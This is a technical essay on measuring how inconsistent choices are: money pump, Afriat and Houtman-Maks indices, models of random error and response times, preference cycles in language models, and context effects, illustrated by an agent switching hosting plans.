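A test that only passes or fails a record is of limited use. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) observes that real purchase records typically contain cycles, so it treats how inconsistent a record is as the more useful question.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring a cycle by the money a trader could extract from it. In the example, a trader could buy (4, 2) for $8 at the second month's prices and sell it to the agent for $10 at the first month's. The trader could do the same with (2, 4) for the same amounts, with the months reversed, making a total profit of $4. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the agent spent on the purchases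 in the cycle, here 4/20, or 20 percent. In a longer cycle, each purchase contributes to the profit the difference between what it cost and what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost at the same prices.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far the agent's budgets must shrink before GARP holds. For a fraction *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than *e* times what the agent spent. The index is the largest *e* at which GARP holds. At *e* = 0.9, each $10 budget shrinks to $9, which is still more than the $8 bundle costs, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8, each budget shrinks to exactly $8. Neither preference is then strict and GARP holds, so the index is 0.8.

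The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest consistent part of the record, which is one purchase out of two in the example. It also works without prices. The hosting agent's three switches score two out of three, because removing any one of them breaks the cycle. But the agent can't tell from the index which choice to blame, so it is in much the same position as Lichtenstein's student.

It is a coincidence that the first two measures both give a shortfall of 20 percent in the example. They differ on other pairs of purchases:

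| Purchases | Money pump index | Afriat's index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) at prices (2, 1); (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) | 20% | 0.8 | 1 of 2 |
| (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1); (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5) | 35% | 0.8 | 1 of 2 |
| (4, 2) at prices (2, 1); (0, 10) at prices (0.5, 1) | 30% | 1 | 1 of 2 |

### What the numbers mean and where they mislead

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) uses the example in the second row of the table to argue against reading an Afriat index of 0.8 as 20 percent of income wasted, as many economists do. The buyer spent $1 each time, but could have bought the same two bundles for $1.30 in total, or 35 percent less, by buying each at the other's prices. Afriat's index misses most of this saving because it depends only on the weakest link in the cycle. One purchase cost 20 cents more than the alternative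 and the other cost 50 cents more. Shrinking the budgets by 20 percent removes the smaller conflict and breaks the cycle, so the larger one doesn't affect the index.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of cost efficiency, a reading Echenique also prefers. An index of 0.8 means that under some utility function, the agent could never have done better while spending 20 percent less. No utility function allows a figure above 0.8 for every purchase. The 20 percent is therefore a limit on how inefficient any single purchase has to be, not a share of total spending.

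Ties cause a different problem. In the third row, both bundles cost exactly $10 at the first prices, so even the slightest shrinking breaks the cycle and Afriat's index is 1, as it would be for a consistent agent. But at the second prices, the agent paid $10 when the other bundle cost $4. Echenique and colleagues construct a record for which Afriat's index is 1 while the money pump index is arbitrarily close to 100 percent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using Afriat's index to evaluate AI models and shows that testers can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random. He cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's average Afriat index was above 0.997, though on problems with only two goods and fairly few budgets.

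A small change in one choice can make the money pump index jump. If the agent in the third row had bought 10.01 units of storage instead of 10, that bundle would have cost $10.01 at the first prices, more than the agent spent. There would be no cycle, and the index would drop from 30 percent to zero. Andrews considers such jumps a drawback for using the index to train a model.

A record with several cycles has a money pump index for each one, and researchers usually report the average. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form cycles with indices of 25, 20 and 12.5 percent, for an average of 19.2 percent. If the record contained only the worst cycle, the average would be 25 percent, so additional, milder cycles can make an agent look more consistent.

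Afriat's index ignores how often the agent is inconsistent. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of preferences. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two, yet both score 0.8 on Afriat's index. For cycles of two purchases, the money pump index is also the same for both, at 30 percent per cycle. The Houtman-Maks index does distinguish them, with scores of nine out of ten for Alice and five out of ten for Bob.

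But the Houtman-Maks index ignores how bad each inconsistency is. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester point out that if someone with a consistent ranking makes one odd choice from the full menu, the index is the same whether they took the second-best option or the worst. They propose instead to count, for each choice, how many options on the menu rank above the one taken, and to use the ranking that makes the total smallest. With ten hosting plans, taking the second-best would count as 1 and taking the worst as 9. This measure needs no prices, so it suits an agent that chooses from menus.

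*Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019) adds that when some choices are random errors, the Houtman-Maks index underestimates how many mistakes a person makes. An error that happens to fit the rest of the record creates no cycle, so the index does not count it. Afriat's index has the opposite fault, since one extreme purchase can determine the whole score.

### Fast checks and slow measures

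An agent can quickly check whether a long record is consistent, but it may not be able to compute how inconsistent the record is. The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the length of the record. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases could form about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles. The agent doesn't have to list them when it uses the table of marks, because the table only has to show whether a violation exists.

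Afriat's index is also fast to compute, since it requires little more than repeating the consistency check for different values of *e*. Finding the Houtman-Maks index is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every long record. Cherchye and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the correct one. Similarly, for preferences inferred from surveys, *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) gives a fast test of consistency but proves that finding the matching Houtman-Maks index is NP-hard.

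Computing the average or median money pump index is NP-hard too, according to *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues on the original proposal. The highest and lowest values over all cycles are easier to find. Kader estimates the average by sampling. His method puts the purchases in random order, checks all pairs and the cycles formed by neighbors in that order, and corrects for finding short cycles more often than long ones. It repeats this with new orders until the estimate settles, usually after just over a thousand repetitions.

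These results concern the worst cases. An agent with 26 purchases could find its Houtman-Maks index by having a computer test all 67 million subsets, but it would need a better method for a record of several hundred purchases.

### Nearly four hundred inconsistent households

Echenique and colleagues tried their index on the grocery purchases of 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city from June 1991 to June 1993. They kept only food, treated each brand as a separate good, and grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods. There were too many possible cycles to check them all, so they checked only those of two, three or four periods.

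Of the households studied, 396, or about 80 percent, violated GARP. Comparing periods in pairs was enough to detect all but one of them, which required a longer cycle. The average violating household had six cycles, out of 95,225 possible among two, three or four periods. The average money pump index was about 6 percent, which is $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Kader later estimated the average over cycles of every length for the same households and got 6.07 percent, so leaving out cycles of more than four periods had made almost no difference to the average.

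The researchers judged these violations small because the sums were modest and only a few households had a typical cycle above 10 percent. They also used shelf prices and left out coupons, because the data showed a coupon only when a household used it. Households may therefore have paid different prices from those in the analysis, and a statistical test for random error could not rule out that these differences explained the cycles.

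Afriat's index made the violations look even smaller, with an average shortfall of 2.3 percent. The correlation between the two measures was 0.78 for cycles of two periods, but it fell to 0.52 with cycles of three and four included. This drop would be expected if Afriat's index counts only the weakest link, since a longer cycle has more links that the index leaves out.

Nobody collected the six percent, which would be a considerable loss if someone took it every month. The households paid the store and took home the groceries they had chosen. Echenique and colleagues call the trader in their calculation "a fictional character." To take the money, a real trader would have had to know what each household was going to buy, get the food at another month's prices, and sell it to the household in place of the supermarket.

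An agent that finds a positive index in its own record should read it the same way. The index shows how much a trader could have taken, but the agent has to check its balance to find out whether one did. The hosting agent's three switches left it with the same plan and $60 less. When it bought computing and storage over two months, it spent $20 and received both bundles, and no trader made the $4.

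## Ruling out random error

A single mistake could have produced the hosting agent's cycle of three choices. If the agent really ranks plan A above B and B above C, it may have misread a page in January and paid for C when it should have kept A. Its choices in February and March would then have been correct. Before the agent concludes that its preferences are inconsistent, it has to work out how easily mistakes produce cycles.

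### One mistake in three choices

Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, chooses once from each pair, and picks the wrong option with probability *e* each time, independently of its other choices. Its choices form a cycle if it gets only the choice between A and C wrong, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)². They form the opposite cycle if it gets only that choice right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The total probability of a cycle is *e*(1 − *e*), so an agent that errs 10 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance of showing a cycle that isn't in its preferences.

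A longer record gives mistakes more opportunities. Ten hosting plans contain 120 sets of three, so an agent with the same error rate that chose once between every two plans would show about 11 false cycles on average. It can reduce this number by facing each choice five times and counting the option it took most often:

| Error rate | Chance of a false cycle, one choice per pair | Chance of a false cycle, majority of five |
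|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 21% | 13.6% |

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps less when errors are frequent, as they tend to be when two options are almost equally good. It doesn't help at all if the agent makes the same mistake every time. A language model normally assigns a probability to each possible answer and samples one. If its settings make it always give the most probable answer, it will usually give the same answer each time, and the majority answer will be no more reliable than a single one.

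### What choice frequencies can reveal

An agent that has faced the same pair many times can calculate *p*(A,B), the share of those occasions on which it chose A over B. Researchers check such frequencies against three conditions:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if *p*(A,B) and *p*(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then *p*(A,C) is at least 1/2.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** if *p*(A,B) and *p*(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then *p*(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of them.
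- **The triangle inequality:** *p*(A,B) + *p*(B,C) − *p*(A,C) is at most 1. Put another way, the frequencies around the loop, *p*(A,B) + *p*(B,C) + *p*(C,A), add up to at most 2.

The conditions have to hold however the options are labeled. They give different verdicts on these four agents:

| Agent | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
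| One ranking, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.9 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Switches between three rankings | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| One ranking, unequal errors | 95% | 95% | 25% | 2.15 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Cyclic preferences, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The switching agent draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random before every choice. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the agent chooses the first option in each of these pairs two-thirds of the time. It therefore fails weak stochastic transitivity, even though every ranking it uses is transitive.

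The triangle inequality allows for such switching. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three steps around a loop, so the frequencies of an agent that mixes rankings can't add up to more than 2. The cyclic agent's frequencies add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

A sum above 2 can still come from a transitive agent that makes mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of the agent with unequal errors, which has a single ranking but errs 5 percent of the time on two of the choices and 25 percent on the third. If a transitive agent chooses correctly more than half the time on each choice, the step that goes against its ranking contributes less than 1/2, so its sum stays below 2.5, while the cyclic agent's sum is above 2.5.

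True cycles can also go undetected under all three conditions. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, imagines a group in which a third of the people have the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, a third have the opposite cycle, and a third rank X above Y above Z. Two-thirds of the group then choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z. These frequencies look transitive, although two-thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. A single agent that had each of these three patterns equally often would leave the same frequencies in its record.

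Finding no significant violation also doesn't show that an agent's preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that the condition fails and looking for evidence against that assumption. Suppose an agent has chosen ten times between each pair of three options, and followed the same ranking in nine of the ten choices for each pair. The test statistic is then about 7.4, well above the 4.23 needed for 5 percent significance in large samples. If the agent followed the ranking only six times out of ten, the statistic is 0.4, and it would need more than 100 comparisons of each pair at that ratio to confirm that its choices are transitive.

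Even if an agent repeated its choices without limit, their frequencies might not reveal whether its preferences are inconsistent. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove that a large class of nontransitive preferences produces the same choice frequencies as a transitive model. The agent in the transitive model randomizes deliberately, balancing the value of the options against a penalty that depends on the probabilities it chooses. Because this penalty can differ between menus, the model can produce frequencies that a mixture of rankings cannot. They conclude that researchers need other evidence, such as how long each decision took, to distinguish transitive from nontransitive preferences.

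### Estimating errors from repeated answers

Choice frequencies don't show which choices occurred together. The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum and others developed, uses this information. Each participant answers the same questions twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that nobody's true preferences change during the session, so if someone answers the same question differently the second time, one of the answers must be an error.

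If people err with probability *e*, independently each time, their two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). In a worked example from Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, 20 of 100 people change their answer, which gives an error rate of 0.113. Three-quarters of all answers favor option A, but some of those are mistakes by people who prefer B. If *q* is the share of people who truly prefer A, then

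0.75 = *q*(1 − 0.113) + (1 − *q*) × 0.113

and *q* is 0.823. So a quarter of the answers favored B, but only about 18 percent of the people truly preferred it.

Three pairwise choices have eight possible answer patterns, two of which are cyclic. When people make all three choices twice, there are 64 possible combinations of patterns. The researcher looks for the error rates and the shares of people with each true pattern that best fit the number of people in each combination, then fits the model again with both cyclic shares set to zero. If the fit becomes much worse, errors and transitive preferences alone don't explain the answers.

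Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) used an early version of this approach in *Intransitive cycles*. A model with cyclic types fitted their data no better than one without them, and they attributed the cycles they observed to random error. Unequal error rates can also make one direction of cycle much more common than the other, which researchers had previously taken as a sign of real cycles. The agent with unequal errors in the table, for example, would show one cycle about 23 percent of the time and its opposite about 0.2 percent.

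An agent could apply the model to itself by answering the three questions twice in each of many episodes. Its preferences could differ between episodes, as they can between people, but would have to stay the same within each episode. It should not be able to see its first answers when it gives the second, because it might copy them, and the model would then count a copied error as a preference.

### What fast choices reveal

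The response-time method of Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani uses a pattern that psychologists have observed for more than a century. People decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and they make more mistakes when they value the options almost equally. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be errors. If random error caused most cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice.

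The method reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if, for every time limit *t*, the person chose *x* at least as often as *y* among the decisions that took less than *t*. The preference is strict if, for some *t*, the person chose *x* more often. Choosing *x* more often overall isn't enough, because the person may have chosen *y* in most of the fast decisions.

To see why the condition works, suppose the person's strength of preference takes some value *v* each time they face the pair. They choose *x* if *v* is positive and *y* if it is negative, and they decide faster the further *v* is from zero. If *x* leads at every time limit, then for any number *s*, values above *s* are at least as common as values below −*s*, so the average of *v* can't be negative. The method assumes that random influences cancel out on average, so the average of *v* is the true preference.

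The method allows errors to be lopsided and to differ from pair to pair, so it assumes less than most methods. A mixture of rankings also can't produce a false cycle. If each ranking comes from a utility function, the average of those functions is also a utility function, and its differences can't all be positive around a loop. An earlier version, in *Time will tell* (2018), assumed transitivity, so it could reveal at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The 2024 version drops this assumption and can reveal all three.

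Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied it to two existing experiments in which people chose between lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. Two people from the smaller experiment show how the method separates cases that look alike:

| | Participant 26 | Participant 27 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 29% chance of $500 over 32% chance of $475, in 55% of trials | 41% chance of $400 over 38% chance of $425, in 65% of trials |
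| Second choice | 32% chance of $475 over 35% chance of $450, in 80% of trials | 38% chance of $425 over 35% chance of $450, in 90% of trials |
| Third choice | 35% chance of $450 over 29% chance of $500, in 60% of trials | 35% chance of $450 over 41% chance of $400, in 60% of trials |
| Preferences revealed by response times | The first two | All three |

Participants 26 and 27 both violate weak stochastic transitivity, but only participant 27 has a revealed cycle. The result for participant 26 is inconclusive because the lottery chosen more often overall in the third comparison was not chosen more often at every time limit.

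The method could determine every preference in 21 percent of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54 percent in the smaller one. For the average participant, 19 percent of these were truly cyclic in the larger experiment and 14 percent in the smaller one. Many followed the pattern of Mr. S. and his three jobs. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed all of those steps in a single choice for a much larger prize.

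### Three percent or nineteen percent

Birnbaum's 2023 study found far fewer cycles. It used sets of three gambles, X, Y and Z, whose prizes depended on whether a marble was red, white or blue. X paid more than Y for two of the three colors, Y paid more than Z for two, and Z paid more than X for two. Anyone who chose by counting colors, as the hosting agent counts criteria, would have chosen X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The 220 students answered every question about four such sets four times.

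The first time through, 155 of 1,760 sets of answers (8.8 percent) were cyclic, almost exactly what the formula gives for someone with transitive preferences and a 10 percent error rate. Participants repeated only 41 of these cycles the second time. After correcting for errors, Birnbaum estimated that about 3 percent of the true patterns were cyclic. He considers this statistically significant but too rare to base a general theory of choice on.

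Part of the disagreement comes from what the percentages measure. The 19 and 14 percent from the response-time study are shares of the loops in which the method could determine every preference. Multiplying the averages suggests that the method found cycles in roughly 4 and 7 percent of all possible loops, which is closer to Birnbaum's figure. But these are minimums, since the undetermined loops may also include cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suspect that they do, because violations of weak stochastic transitivity were about as common among all loops as revealed cycles were among the determined loops.

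The experiments also differed in their gambles and in how often people repeated each choice. These differences seem to matter a great deal, because estimates from the true-and-error model vary widely between experiments. Birnbaum's reanalysis of an experiment with 100 people and 11 sets of gambles estimated the rate of one kind of cycle at 18 percent on average, and at 34 to 51 percent in three of the sets. The model fitted the set with 51 percent badly, since many people abandoned the cycle after ranking the gambles in an intervening task. A later study of 22 people found a rate of 14 percent. The 2023 study found only 3 percent, although it reused four sets that had produced many cycles before.

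Birnbaum offers several possible reasons for the drop. In the 22-person study, some people began to choose in cycles only after many sessions, but the 2023 study was short. The 2023 study also included extra questions in which one gamble was plainly better, which may have changed how people approached the other questions. Finally, a sample of 22 people is too small for a reliable estimate. None of these reasons fully explains the 18 percent, which came from a short experiment with 100 people.

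Both methods could also overcount cycles. Someone who has seen the same two lotteries 20 times may answer quickly out of habit, and with the response-time method, that speed would look like a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant difference in revealed cycles between the first and second halves of sessions, which is some evidence against this. In the true-and-error model, a mistaken answer that someone remembers and repeats would seem to be a true preference.

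The rarer true cycles are, the less an agent should trust a cycle it finds in its own record. Suppose that 3 percent of its sets of three options are truly cyclic and that it errs in 10 percent of its choices. If it has made each choice once, only about one in five of the cycles it finds will be real. If it has made each choice five times and uses the majority, almost four in five will be. A figure for students choosing between gambles may not apply to the agent, but repeating choices matters more when true cycles are rare.

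### Language models with more than one ranking

Language models often choose in cycles, and researchers usually treat this as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven models with downloadable weights. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing which of two cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

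If a model gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise to it before each comparison, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the observed choice frequencies fell short of this condition on average. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a single ranking, with the chance of choosing an item depending on how far apart the two items were. The models' shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every model and task, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

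With so many comparisons, even tiny departures from a single ranking are statistically significant. Qwen 3.6 35B exceeded the simulated shortfall by only 0.0002 when it compared city populations. OLMo 3 7B exceeded it by 0.09 on the choices about the runaway car.

Chawla and colleagues reject random utility models, by which they mean one set of scores plus independent noise. Economists usually use the term more broadly and allow the noise in different options' values to be correlated. Random utility then includes every mixture of rankings, including the switching agent above. The test doesn't rule out random utility in this sense, and the explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model.

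They propose that a language model answers each question from one of several rankings, with some answers chosen as if by coin toss. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and its advantage was largest on half-lives and the runaway car. The rankings sometimes reflected different values and sometimes confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others, which together accounted for 41 percent of its answers.

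A mixture doesn't explain every case. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture shrank to a single ranking, although the earlier test had found more inconsistency than independent noise would produce. Chawla and colleagues also can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise around one. And since they fitted only transitive rankings, their results show that the models needn't have cyclic preferences, but don't rule them out.

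Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They had five models, including GPT-5.2, decide which of two moral violations was worse, with seven moral principles at stake. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't have to estimate it from repeated answers. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, for 60 sets in all:

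| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The two studies are compatible because they tested mixtures of rankings differently. Chawla and colleagues checked whether a mixture predicted choices better than a single ranking, and they allowed for additional noise. Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to match a mixture exactly. If a model always chooses X over Y and Y over Z but is evenly split between X and Z, no mixture fits, since every ranking it uses would have to put X above Z. Yet the model hardly has a cycle, because it doesn't favor Z over X. The 24 sets that failed the weakest condition are stronger evidence, because each contains a cycle in which the model favors each option over the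 next. Even a weak cycle matters if the model always gives its most probable answer, because it will then follow the cycle every time, even if each step has a probability of only 51 percent.

Averaging can hide such loops. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. An agent that pools its choices across different situations can therefore find an order it never followed in any of them.

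More capable models tend to show fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle on a set of questions from Quora. The more capable models also had stronger preferences, which lead to fewer mistakes. The trend could therefore come partly from a decline in random error, and it doesn't show that true cycles are becoming rarer.

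### Pumping an agent that switches rankings

A trader can take money from an agent that switches between rankings, even if the agent's preferences are never cyclic at any one moment. Suppose the hosting agent starts with plan A and, before each decision, picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA or CAB at random. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $20 for each trade and repeating any offer the agent refuses. The agent accepts each offer with probability 2/3. After an average of 4.5 offers, it is back at plan A and has paid $60.

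| Agent | Chance of accepting C for A, B for C, A for B | Average number of offers per $60 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, 10% errors | 90%, 90%, 90% | 3.3 |
| Switches between three rankings | 67%, 67%, 67% | 4.5 |
| One ranking, 10% errors | 10%, 90%, 90% | 12.2 |

The last row shows that mistakes alone can make an agent pay, although a real agent might be more careful when a mistake costs $20. A trader needs only two plans to exploit the switching agent. Because the agent sometimes prefers A to B and sometimes B to A, the trader can sell it A and B alternately. These reversals also help identify a switching agent from its record. When it faces the same pair twice, it reverses its choice 44 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for an agent that errs one time in ten.

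Whether the agent's preferences are inconsistent depends on the period considered. They are consistent at the moment of each choice, but Davidson and colleagues treated preferences as dispositions that last for some time, and over a month this agent has no stable ranking of the plans. It is also worse off by its own standards, because it prefers plan A with $500 to plan A with $440 under all three of its rankings. The conclusion would be less clear if the agent had slowly changed its mind over many months.

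Taking a majority vote, which protects an agent from random error, makes this problem worse. If the switching agent chooses once between each pair, its choices form a cycle a third of the time. If it chooses five times between each pair and takes the majority, the results form a cycle half the time, and with enough repetitions they almost always do. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, in which voters with consistent rankings produce a cyclic majority. Chawla and colleagues call a language model with several rankings a "parliament of thoughts." If such a model answered every question many times and acted on the most common answer, it could turn harmless disagreement between its rankings into a reliable cycle.

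The agent would do better to draw one ranking and keep it. With ABC, it would keep plan A. With CAB, it would pay $20 for C, and with BCA, it would pay $40 to reach B. In each case it would end up with its favorite plan and refuse the trader's next offer.

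## Ruling out differences of context

Repeated choices can form a cycle even when the agent makes each of them without error, because the context may differ from one choice to the next. Context means the features of a choice other than the options being compared, such as the menu, the order and the wording. For example, the hosting agent might choose plan A over plan B only when the page lists A first. Some of these features are good reasons to choose differently and some are not, so the agent has to sort them before it can call its preferences cyclic.

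### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a guest at a dinner table who politely takes nothing if the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. Her choices seem to reveal that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, but she is following a rule against taking the last one.

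The same politeness can produce a full cycle. In a version from Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, a host offers two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, the orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one, because it would be rude to leave the host the smaller apple. The cycle vanishes if the big apple counts as two options:

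big apple, leaving the orange ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, leaving the small one

An agent can also learn something from which options are on the menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest learns from the extra option what kind of house it is. Similarly, if a hosting provider starts selling emergency data recovery, an agent might reasonably avoid all the provider's plans, including those the agent used to like.

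Bossert and Suzumura build a norm into a test of consistency by listing the options it forbids on each menu, then comparing each choice only with the options permitted on that menu. When the basket holds one apple, the norm forbids the guest to take it, so taking nothing reveals no preference. When it holds two, she takes one and reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing. The two choices no longer conflict. An agent could use this method for rules set by its owner, such as a ban on buying from certain suppliers.

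### When a difference counts

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for deciding when a fuller description is legitimate. Under this rule, two outcomes count as separate options exactly when some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference" (quoted in Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). Gustafsson's proposal for naming options in the record applies the same idea.

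In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. If he is right, staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is worse than staying at home after refusing to visit Rome. The two are then different outcomes, so his preferences are consistent.

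Without such a rule, an agent can explain away any cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Herb can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen," and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can be removed in the same way, so transitivity would rule out nothing. Bossert and Suzumura's method has the same weakness if an agent may invent norms afterwards, because the agent could declare that a norm had forbidden every option it rejected, and its choices would then reveal nothing about its preferences.

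Broome's rule blocks Herb's excuse, but it requires a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this is a serious problem for moderate Humeans, who hold the common view that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations are. If they need the rule to keep transitivity from becoming empty, they have to call some single preferences irrational, such as Herb's preference for one way of owning Fiat over another.

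The rule can also be hard to apply. In Filipović's variation, Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly refusing the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. To know whether this feeling justifies a preference, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, but that depends on whether Maurice is right to give it any weight. Filipović concludes that it would be better to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity does not apply everywhere. An agent would still have to work out whether transitivity applies to the cycle in its record.

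The philosopher James Dreier offered a test that depends on what the person cares about. As Mamou explains it, we ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home as it is when the alternative is Rome. If he would prefer staying at home, he cares about the difference between the two ways of staying at home. If he had never noticed the cycle, or doesn't care about the difference, his preferences are irrational. This test suits an agent checking for losses by its own standards, because the agent only needs to know whether it has these concerns, not whether they are justified.

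Mamou objects that Dreier's question can pick out the wrong difference. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice but stays at home because Rome would make her homesick if she knew she could have stayed. She cares about a feature of going to Rome, so asking her about two ways of staying at home won't reveal it. Someone could also pass the test by preferring home to mountaineering for a reason unrelated to the cycle. The agent should therefore say which feature it cares about before testing whether it really cares about that feature.

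### Guarding against excuses

Before it looks at its record, an agent can list the features that may count as differences, which makes redescription harder to abuse. The hosting agent might list the length of the contract and the location of the servers, but not the position of a plan on the page. An agent that runs in episodes could write the list in an episode without access to its past choices and store it where later episodes can't change it. If it later finds a cycle that only an unlisted feature would explain, it should treat that explanation as a guess to test on new choices.

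The feature should also explain choices outside the cycle. A guest who leaves the last apple to be polite should usually leave the last biscuit too. If Maurice cares about avoiding cowardice, that concern should affect what he does when a colleague needs defending. Herb's dislike of a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen explains only the choice he introduced it to explain.

Finally, the agent can check whether a difference of context matters to it by asking whether it would pay to have an option removed. Dreier's question is about a choice nobody can face, because Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and staying at home without having been offered mountaineering. But he can choose which offers to receive. If he minds looking like a coward, he should be willing to pay a friend a little not to invite him to the mountains. Herb, who cares only about returns, should pay nothing to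 have Volkswagen removed from the list. The hosting agent can ask itself whether it would pay a dollar to buy plan A from a page that doesn't mention plan C.

Willingness to pay shows that the agent treats the two outcomes as different when it has something to lose, though the concern it pays to protect might be a whim. The agent could also claim to value trading itself, but it would have to show that this was worth the fees.

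### Changing one feature at a time

Some features of a choice shouldn't matter to the agent, and it can test whether they do. It first repeats each pair in the cycle several times with the menu, order, labels and wording held fixed. It then repeats the pairs with one feature changed at a time, restoring each feature before changing the next. If the cycle persists through every change, these features probably didn't cause it. If the cycle breaks or reverses when one of them changes, that feature is the likely cause.

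Changing one feature at a time takes 75 choices with three pairs, five repetitions, and one alternative for each of the four features. It can miss a cycle that depends on two features at once, such as when a plan wins only if it is both listed first and labeled "recommended." Testing all 16 combinations would detect such a cycle but take 240 choices.

The order of the options needs particular care. If the agent always takes the first option and the test lists the plans alphabetically, it will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks like a consistent ranking. If the test lists them as A and B, B and C, then C and A, the same habit produces a cycle. The test therefore has to present every pair in both orders.

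Suppose the hosting agent values plan A at $102, B at $101 and C at $100, but adds $25 to whichever plan comes first on the page. A switch still costs $20. In January the agent is on plan A and the page lists C first. C seems worth $125 and A $102, so the agent pays to switch. The page lists B first in February and A first in March, and the agent pays to switch both times. It is back on plan A with $60 less, as in the original example, though its underlying ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C.

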